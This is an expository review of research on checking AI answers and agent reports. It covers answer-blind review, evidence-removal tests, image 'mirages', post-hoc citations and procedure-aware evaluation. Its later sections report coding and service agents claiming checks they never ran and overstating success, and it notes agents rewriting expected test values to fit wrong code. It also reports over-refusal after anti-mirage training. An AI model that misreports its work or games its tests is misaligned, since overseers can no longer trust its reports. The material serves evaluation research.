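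The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a reviewer flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. A reviewer that guesses scores 0.5. Knowing the answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. When the solution's answer was wrong, the share of flawed solutions that reviewers flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. When the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, the share fell by 8.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −19.6 to +3.0 points, so the drop is not firm evidence of harm.

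A program with no knowledge of physics could do better on this measure by flagging every solution whose answer differed from the key. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888, but it would miss all 24 flawed solutions that reached correct answers.

A reviewer has some reason to be less suspicious of a solution when its answer is right. In this collection, 45% of all solutions contained an error, compared with 16% of those with correct answers. But a reviewer that has already found a false step should not drop its objection just because the answer is right.

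To isolate the effect of the answer, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions the same and changed only what they told the reviewers. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than when reviewers had the true answer, and 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, where they had no answer key.

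The false key even led reviewers to pass solutions whose errors they could find on their own. In 177 cases, a reviewer working blind had identified the exact first false step. Reviewers passed 2 of these solutions when given the true answer, and 98 when given a false key that agreed with the solution.

In the reverse test, the researchers took 50 sound solutions with right answers and told reviewers that a different, wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged solutions, the reviewer blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning that the researchers considered sound, rather than only noting that the conclusion disagreed with the key.

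More capable reviewers also passed more flawed solutions when the false key matched their answers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when reviewing blind, but 19% when it saw the matching key. Wrong keys also occur by accident. Among 99 physics questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

### Explanations and human readers

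People who cannot check an answer themselves may judge it by its explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

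| What participants saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, and only weakly, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 4 points and each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Reasoning traces made people accept more right answers but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

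A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the first model had answered, so they did not record how the first model reached its answer. Yet in 83% of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual traces. A reader who wants to know where an answer came from may therefore prefer a tidy justification to the actual record.

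### What answer-blind review gains

In an answer-blind review, the reviewer checks the reasoning without knowing the correct answer. This protects the review from a wrong answer key and measures more accurately how well the reviewer can check an argument, but it does not make the reviewer good at checking. In the physics study, blind reviewers flagged about 52% of the correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, compared with about 44% when they knew the answer, a difference that could be chance. They also wrongly flagged about 35% of the sound solutions, compared with 24% when they knew the answer.

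The choice of reviewer can matter more than whether the reviewer is given the correct answer. Without the correct answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of all flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones. The weakest reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged 97% of the flawed solutions, but only because it flagged nearly every solution.

Withholding the answer key also does little if the reviewer can easily solve the problem, as the graders of the altered mathematics solutions did. One remedy is to hide the solution's conclusion too. Yeadon and colleagues showed reviewers one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, but balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614. This method gives reviewers another chance to raise a false alarm at every step, so the result does not show that hiding the conclusion is itself harmful.

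Reviewers located errors better when they gave a blind verdict first and then saw the correct answer. They named the exact first false step in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 26% when they only worked blind. They also flagged 94% of the wrong answers they had previously passed. However, when they saw that an answer was right, they withdrew some correct objections to the reasoning. A developer could prevent this by keeping the blind verdict on record and using the answer key only to add objections, though this would also keep the blind reviewers' false alarms.

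All these methods need written reasoning, and people outside the company that made a model often cannot see all of it. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the actual traces. Sun and colleagues had to rely on such summaries when they classified how some of the models graded. A summary can leave out a false step. If a model gives only a final answer, an answer-blind reviewer has no steps to check and needs another kind of test, such as changing the evidence.

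## Answers given without the evidence, and tests that change the evidence

In the early 1900s, a horse in Germany called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. He showed no working, so audiences could judge only his answers, which were nearly always right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. *Clever Hans* (1907) reports that Hans solved 29 of 31 problems when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when the questioner did not.

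Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping. When Hans reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up a little without realising it, which was his cue to stop.

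If an answer stays the same when the deciding evidence changes, the answer did not depend on that evidence. In an evidence test, the tester removes or alters the evidence and asks again. This is a practical version of Nozick's sensitivity condition. The test needs no written reasoning, but the tester has to change the right thing. Giving Hans a different sum would not have exposed him, because a questioner who knew the new total would have signalled that one too. Pfungst had to test him with sums whose totals the questioner did not know.

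The tester also has to remove the evidence completely. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, first supplied smaller blinders that Hans could sometimes see around. In 39 of the 108 tests with these blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans had not seen the questioner. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, which seemed to show that he didn't need to. Someone who hides a documentation page from an agent but leaves a search result that quotes it could make the same mistake.

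### Questions about images that were never sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. They sent these to AI models that accept both images and text, without attaching an image or mentioning that one was missing. They call it a mirage when a model describes the nonexistent image without expressing doubt. The models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time. All of these models now have successors.

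The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. It often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a confident diagnosis of skin cancer. The diagnosis would be correct for some of these patients, even though the model had not seen their photographs.

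To find out how often mirages lead to correct answers, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. The mirage score is the ratio of the two results:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range. The table shows three models' scores, calculated from the researchers' counts, on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Its last column gives accuracy on the questions that remained after a filter described below.

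| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. By these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The mirage score also doesn't correct for chance. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, on which a model that is right 80% of the time with images would have a mirage score of 0.63 if it guessed at random without them. On MicroVQA, however, guessing at random among five options would give about 20%, and all three models did much better than that.

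The researchers also trained a language model on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it was given no X-rays in training or testing. On test questions it had not been trained on, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers could not always tell its explanations from the reference ones.

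The model's correct answers on ReXVQA do not show that it can read X-rays. Unlike the radiologists, it had hundreds of thousands of questions from which to learn which wording goes with which answers. Like Hans, it responded accurately to a cue that its examiners did not know they were giving. This method is reliable on the benchmark but would probably fail on a patient whose X-ray differed from what the question suggested.

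Test designers often look for such cues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method underestimates the problem. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when given the same question without being told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it scored lower when guessing in 23 subject categories, higher in 5 and the same in 2. The researchers infer that a model that answers as if it had the image uses patterns that it does not use when openly guessing. They acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism, and an instruction to guess might also just make a model try less hard.

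Their remedy, B-Clean, is the filter used for the table. It has three steps:

1. Run every model under comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the remaining questions.

This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. On MicroVQA, 240 questions remained, and accuracy fell to roughly chance. The drop does not prove that the models had hardly used the images, because questions that three models all fail without an image may be harder than average or have wrong answers in the key. The filter also discards questions that a model guessed correctly. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

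### Detecting mirages and training against them

Taking the image away shows that a model can answer without it, but not that the model ignores the image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside open models. They labelled a response given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise such responses from the model's activations. On pairs of radiology questions that differed only in wording, a classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used the difference between the two responses in a pair was right 96% or 97% of the time.

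Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from patterns in the text without forming an internal picture. In the second, it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. Rewriting questions to remove textual clues might prevent only the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by intervening in the models. Their label is also indirect, since a model that looks carefully at a normal X-ray may give the same answer it would have given by assuming the X-ray was normal.

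Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model according to how improbable it considered the correct answer. The average penalty for the best model that ignores images exceeds that for the best model that uses them by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is uncertainty, A is the answer, Q is the question and V is the image. The difference is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. It then provides 1 bit of information per question if half the answers are yes, but only 0.29 bits if 95% are yes, so training rewards the model much less for using the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise a model for answering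 when it receives one.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on each question with four different images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and a wrong one of a different kind. They trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining ones involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. These cases require the model to look at the details, and they are also hard to judge. Two people checking a sample disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 blank images.

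The training also led to wrong refusals when the image was valid. Across four runs of one model, the share of valid images for which it wrongly declined to answer ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A model that always declines would never produce a mirage, so a test with the evidence removed needs a companion test with the evidence present.

### A missing fact with two possible values

In the mirage experiments, nobody told the models that the evidence was missing, whereas Bronder told the model that a value was missing and let it look up the value.

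Each table lists five candidates. In one type of task, a candidate qualifies only if every field in its row is "yes", and the model must name the one candidate that qualifies or reply that the table does not establish one. Suppose Candidate A has "yes" in every field, Candidate B has "yes" in every field but one, whose value is missing, and the other three each have a "no". The correct answer depends on the missing value:

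| Missing value for B | Correct answer | If the model names A without checking |
|---|---|---|
| No | A | Right by accident |
| Yes | Not established, because A and B both qualify | Wrong |

If the gap could change the correct answer, Bronder's program flags any answer that names a candidate, so it would flag "A" in both versions.

In the experiment that produced the 21 unsupported answers, Qwen3-32B worked on 64 tables with a decisive gap. It obtained the missing value for 41 of them, replied "not established" for 2, and named a candidate without checking for the other 21. An outcome check would have passed 54 of the 64 answers (84%), including 11 that were right by accident. The evidence supported only 43 (67%).

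The program then fetched the missing value for the 21 flagged tables and let the model answer again. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones, which the evidence now supported.

A second chance might improve answers even without new evidence, so Bronder ran a larger experiment with a control. The model gave 512 first responses to 256 new prompts, and 33 of the responses (6.4%) were unsupported claims. Bronder restored each of those conversations to the point where the model had answered and continued it in three ways: the tool returned a value that undermined the answer, a value that supported it, or a reply of the same length with no value.

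| Tool's reply | Withdrew the claim | Kept the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Value that undermined the answer | 33 | 0 |
| Value that supported the answer | 0 | 33 |
| No value | 0 | 33 |

The three replies differed by a single character, a code that the prompt had explained beforehand. Bronder changed the meanings of the codes from prompt to prompt, so the model could not have succeeded by withdrawing its claim whenever it saw a particular letter. The evidence made the difference rather than the extra turn, since the model kept its claim all 33 times after a lookup that returned no information.

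In one transcript with such an answer, the model noted that the missing field could change whether a second candidate qualified. It then left that candidate out because it could not confirm the field as "yes". This treated unknown as no, which the instructions forbade. The fault was also intermittent. The 33 claims came from 31 prompts, and 29 of those produced the fault in only one of two attempts, so a reviewer who tried each prompt once would have missed the fault in many of them.

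A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the missing value in all 512 of its first responses. It made no unsupported claims, so there was nothing to repair. Bronder does not conclude that Gemma is more careful in general. The two models had different prompt formats, and Gemma ran with settings recommended for Qwen. Gemma might also call the tool whenever it has one. Distinguishing that habit from caution would require testing it on tables with no missing values.

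The artificial tables marked the gap and gave its location, and the agent could fill it with a single call. An agent investigating a real library has to notice for itself that something is missing. Bronder's program also needs a list of the possible values and a formula for the correct answer, which few real tasks supply. The 6.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often models make unsupported claims at work. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that a reviewer without an answer key can sometimes catch lucky answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

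### Problems with a false or irrelevant fact

Testers can also leave all the evidence in place and change one fact to make the problem impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, wrote valid and impossible versions of 30 mechanics problems and gave them to 14 models. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing warned them that a problem might be flawed.

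One pair concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. Under the loads described, the left end rises 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while in the impossible version the gauge shows the same end moving down by 2.84 mm. The rise is one of the required answers, so a model that copied the gauge reading would get that part of the valid version right without doing any mechanics. The impossible version exposes this shortcut. Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the false reading, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the reading confirmed that the end had stayed down. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported that it could not solve the problem.

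Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but it then solved the problem without the gauge and reported "solved". The three recent models that Yang and Wang examined most closely typically failed this way. Together they failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected problem instead. In 5 of those 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, so software that reads only the status and the numbers would miss it.

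In these replies, Fable 5.1 gave the same solution whether or not the gauge agreed with the mechanics, even though it had read the gauge. A tester who changes the evidence and compares only the final answers would mistake a deliberate correction for a failure to read the gauge.

An open model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 valid ones, and each time the only reason it gave was the difficulty of calculating by hand. For some models, solving more valid problems did not mean rejecting more impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

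In a follow-up paper, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models accept impossible designs because they miscalculate the limits. When given steel beams loaded above the point of collapse, Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20, although it solved all 20 valid ones and calculated the limit precisely in all 10 separate questions about it. The researchers then gave it new designs, half of them impossible, and asked only whether each beam could carry its load or each spinning disk could reach its speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and no valid ones, although it had accepted some of those impossible designs when asked for a full set of results. How a tester asks can therefore determine whether a model applies a check it can make.

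The reverse test adds a fact that should not change a sound answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. On average across the models, the passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

| | Without the passage | With the passage |
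|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Right answers, explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Explanations with correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Final answer followed from the explanation | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The last two rows cover responses in which the model had to explain its answer. The irrelevant passage led models into wrong reasoning, but their answers still followed from that reasoning about as often as before. A reader who checked only whether an explanation was internally consistent would therefore have noticed little. Models that reason at length before answering lost as much accuracy as models that do not. On average, the models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was included.

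A drop of this size suggests that some correct answers to the original problems depended on having no distractions. That does not make those answers accidental, since a student who understands a topic can still be misled by a detail that looks relevant. The experiment measures how easily a sound process breaks down, whereas Bronder's experiment detects answers that had no adequate process behind them.

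### Changing the explanation but not the answer

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes to a question that would spoil a model's explanation while leaving its answer correct. Their method, MATCHA, makes the model answer first and explain afterwards. It inserts random fragments of text into the question, then replaces the ones that affect the explanation most with fragments chosen to disrupt it further. A second version slightly alters the numbers the model uses to represent the question, leaving the text unchanged.

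In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. When the question contained some meaningless fragments, a small DeepSeek model still gave the correct total, 16. Its explanation then counted one child's balloons twice and reached 18, and its output mentioned the mismatch.

Inserting text left some initially correct answers unchanged but made their explanations faulty. For five small models, this happened to an average of between 3.7% and 13.7% of initially correct answers. The highest rate for any model and set of questions was 33.1%, from the version that alters the numbers. Choosing fragments carefully helped only a little. On one set of school mathematics problems, random insertions succeeded 10.0% of the time and the full method 14.7%.

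MATCHA shows that a model's explanation can fail while its answer stays the same. This is unsurprising because the models answered before explaining, so they cannot have used the explanation to reach the answer. Models that work through a problem first may depend on their reasoning much more. Llama-3-8B, for example, got only 16.1% of the school problems right when it had to answer without working through them first. The models tested are also old, and GPT-3.5, an early model, judged the explanations. The results apply best to products in which a model answers first and explains afterwards.

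### Citations attached afterwards

A citation is a short explanation of where a claim came from, and a model can add one after making the claim. Many AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages related to a question and the model answers from them, citing the ones it used. Reviewers usually check whether the cited passage supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that this check covers only part of what a citation implies. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the passage, the passage supports the claim, and the passage helped cause the claim.

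They give the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. The model may have read the page and reported it, or it may have recalled the fact and then looked for a page that agreed. The answer and citation are correct and identical in both cases. If the model found the citation afterwards, a reader who only wants to confirm the fact loses nothing, but one who takes the citation as a sign that the model consults its sources is misled. This does harm when the model recalls something false or out of date and cites a page that merely mentions the same words.

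Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, cites passages for their meaning. They took a few words from a claim the model had made, added them to the end of a passage that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. If the model does cite passages for their meaning, it should ignore the added words. When the researchers altered a random passage, the model cited it in 12% of the cases in which it made the same claim again. The figure was 57% for passages the model had marked as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

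In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on smaller models and added a control, because a model might have cited some of those passages anyway. The control made a large difference for passages the model had already cited for another claim. The model had cited all of these passages before the change and 79% to 90% of them after it, counting any citation in the new answer. The second figure looks damning on its own, but by this measure the added words made citations less common.

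Their main test altered passages that the model had not cited. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of the citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

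Khan and Bhuyan also tested three existing search agents, all trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited. The researchers gave every agent the same five passages instead of letting it search, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

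These tests show that a model can cite a passage because it contains matching words, but they are weaker evidence that the answer itself came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following an instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained the words. A more direct test would change the fact in the supporting passage so that it names a different actor. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited that passage, its answer could not have come from there. Wallat and colleagues include this among the conditions for a faithful citation, but their experiment did not test it.

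### Where these tests fail

A tester has to know which fact decides the answer. Bronder built the tables around one such fact, and Yang and Wang calculated theirs. An agent that reads thirty pages before recommending a library may rely on any one of them, or on several that agree. If two pages both state that the library has the option, deleting either leaves the answer unchanged, even if the agent read both carefully. Testers can remove sources in groups, but there are soon too many combinations to test.

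Memory causes a similar difficulty, because an agent that already knows about the option and then confirms it in the documentation will give the same answer if the page is removed. Changing the page to contradict what the agent knows does not always show whether the agent checked it either, since a model that reads that the capital of Germany is Bonn has good reason to keep answering "Berlin". Evidence tests are easiest to interpret when memory cannot supply the answer, as with a table of invented data or the documentation for a company's unpublished library.

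An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Models often answer the same question differently across attempts, as happened with Bronder's prompts, so a tester needs to know how often the answer changes when the input stays the same. A blank image or a stray phrase may also confuse a model. Bronder used an uninformative reply, and Khan and Bhuyan used unaltered passages, to rule out such explanations.

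Finally, a model may recognise that the input has been altered. In Yang and Wang's first set of problems, the changed value alone, such as the load or speed, was often enough to tell the impossible versions from the valid ones. It separated them with a score between 0.94 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a model could have done well by rejecting numbers that looked extreme. The researchers removed this clue in their follow-up, where the score was between 0.48 and 0.57. Blank images are even easier to recognise. The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained learned to decline them perfectly but still made mistakes about another patient's X-ray. GPT-5.1 answered differently once it had information that an image was missing, so a model that detects a test may not behave as it does in ordinary use. The most informative alterations are therefore ones that could occur in ordinary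 use, such as an outdated page or a file from the wrong project. Even these test only whether an answer depends on the evidence. If an agent claims to have run a check twice, a reviewer still has to compare that claim with a log.

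## Reports of checks that were never made, and comparison with the record

An agent that writes "I checked the documentation, and the library supports the option" makes one claim about the library and another about its own actions. A reader can verify the claim about the library by reading the documentation, but needs a log of the agent's actions to verify that the agent checked.

People rarely read a log unless something has gone wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a user whose server failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist. The user restarted the server, saw the same errors and objected. The agent reread its code only after this objection, and found that the code discarded every database command. If another part of the program had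 happened to create the tables, the server would have started and the user would have had no reason to doubt the report. If, for example, 95 of 100 jobs with false reports turn out right, and people read the logs only after failures, they will discover at most 5 of the false reports.

### Successful tasks with faulty procedures

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for faults in tasks that agents had completed successfully. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop, played by another language model. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Success depends mainly on the final state of the database.

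Cao and colleagues call their method procedure-aware evaluation. It compares what the agent read, said and did, using four conditions:

- Data faithfulness: the data that the agent gives the customer match what its tools have returned.
- Policy faithfulness: the agent's statements about the rules match the written policy.
- Policy compliance: the agent's actions obey the policy.
- Execution consistency: the actions that the agent claims to have taken match the actions it took.

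In one airline case, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a "regular" member. When she asked to take the matter further, GPT-5 transferred her to a human agent with a summary that called her a Gold member and included her user ID. The benchmark counted this as a success because GPT-5 had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged.

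The agent described its actions accurately, since it announced a transfer and made one. But its summary contradicted what the tool had returned, which is a failure of data faithfulness. A reviewer who confirmed only that a lookup had taken place would have missed this error. The human colleague, seeing a user ID beside "Gold member", might well have assumed that the agent had confirmed the user's status.

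Cao and colleagues added two requirements about service: the agent must respect the customer's stated wishes and must answer direct questions. An AI judge marked each of the six requirements 1 or 0, and the researchers multiplied these marks by the benchmark's own score:

gated success = benchmark success × the six marks multiplied together

A single breach therefore turns a success into a failure. The researchers use the term "corrupt success" for a task that passes the benchmark but fails this stricter test.

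| Model and setting | Benchmark success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one requirement. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 did better than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own score but worse when the score included the requirements.

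Only a minority of these breaches were false reports about the agent's actions. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and classified about 22 as mismatches between words and actions, compared with 58 as misstatements of policy. In a typical mismatch, the customer agreed to a transfer or cancellation and the agent never carried it out.

The judge was GPT-5, one of the three models tested. The researchers confirmed 124 of its 131 verdicts, so it seldom raised false alarms. They did not read the successes it had passed, so nobody knows how many breaches it missed. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of corrupt success, but a model may overlook faults it tends to commit itself. The researchers' case notes are also inconsistent in places. In one, they treat the statement that customers cannot add insurance after booking as correct, while in another, about the same task,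 they count it as an invented rule.

The benchmark has faults too. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 refused and offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy permitted. The program playing the customer accepted, but its message also contained the code that ends a session, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking. The benchmark recorded a success because the database had not changed, and would have recorded a failure if GPT-5 had made the booking. The same fault explains several of the 22 mismatches, where the agent seemed to abandon an action but the session had ended before it could act.

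### What coding agents report about their work

Yang and colleagues studied real conversations between software developers and coding agents. After a long task, the agent usually writes a work report describing what it changed and what it established. Developers may read little else before accepting the work, and an agent that continues the job later may rely on the same report.

The researchers sampled 435 reports. One of them compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, so an unfaithful claim could still be true. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of these contained three or more.

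Yang and colleagues examined the kinds of faulty claims agents make, using a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project. |
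| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated the cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a repaired service was healthy, but the health check had examined the old version. |

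Many of these agents had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the old version of the service was healthy. A reader who spot-checked either fact would have found it true and might have trusted the rest of the report.

Yang and colleagues used the categories to build FaithDetector, in which GPT-6 Astra picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares them with the earlier records. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.93% of its alarms were right (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

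F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gave an F1 score of 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, with an average (macro-F1) of 93.06%. Simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims gave a macro-F1 of 80.42%.

FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Some of its false alarms came from applying too strict a standard of evidence. In one case, an agent reported that installing some packages had created a certain file, which a successful installation normally does. The detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

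### Checks that did not cover the final code, and checks that could not fail

Coding agents can also report a check that they did run but that no longer applies. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the builders' final reports with their logs, delivered files and feedback. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve an existing agent. In all nine contradicted reports, the builders claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which builders admitted partial completion or failure.

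In four of the six reports on newly built agents, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The last edit may have been harmless, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not confirm that without running the program again.

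An agent may also run its final code and learn little, because its tests would almost certainly pass even if the code were wrong. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents programming tasks in finite element analysis, which calculates how structures bend or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. They examined 249 completed submissions that had failed an independent evaluation and asked why the agents' own checks had not caught the failures.

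| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | 73.1% | The agent tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on distorted shapes. |
| Generic checks | 70.3% | The agent took general properties, such as symmetry, as proof that its formulas were right. |
| Error shared by code and test | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter in the same way in both. |
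| Test changed to fit the code | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected value with its own wrong result. |
| Code changed after testing | 6.0% | The agent edited a calculation after its tests had passed and did not run them again. |
| Test too lenient | 4.4% | The agent allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

One submission could have several weaknesses. AI judges assigned the labels, and three of them agreed on every label for only 104 of the 249 submissions. A fourth model resolved the disagreements on the rest.

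An agent with a test that accepts zero can truthfully report that its code passed. The report would match the log, but the pass would be almost no evidence that the code was correct, even if it was. A reviewer can expose such a test by running it on a program with a planted fault. Hamdi and colleagues did something similar in a separate experiment, where a test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected known faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 did best of 15 models at writing the programs, with 87.1% correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra did best on tests, with 82.6%.

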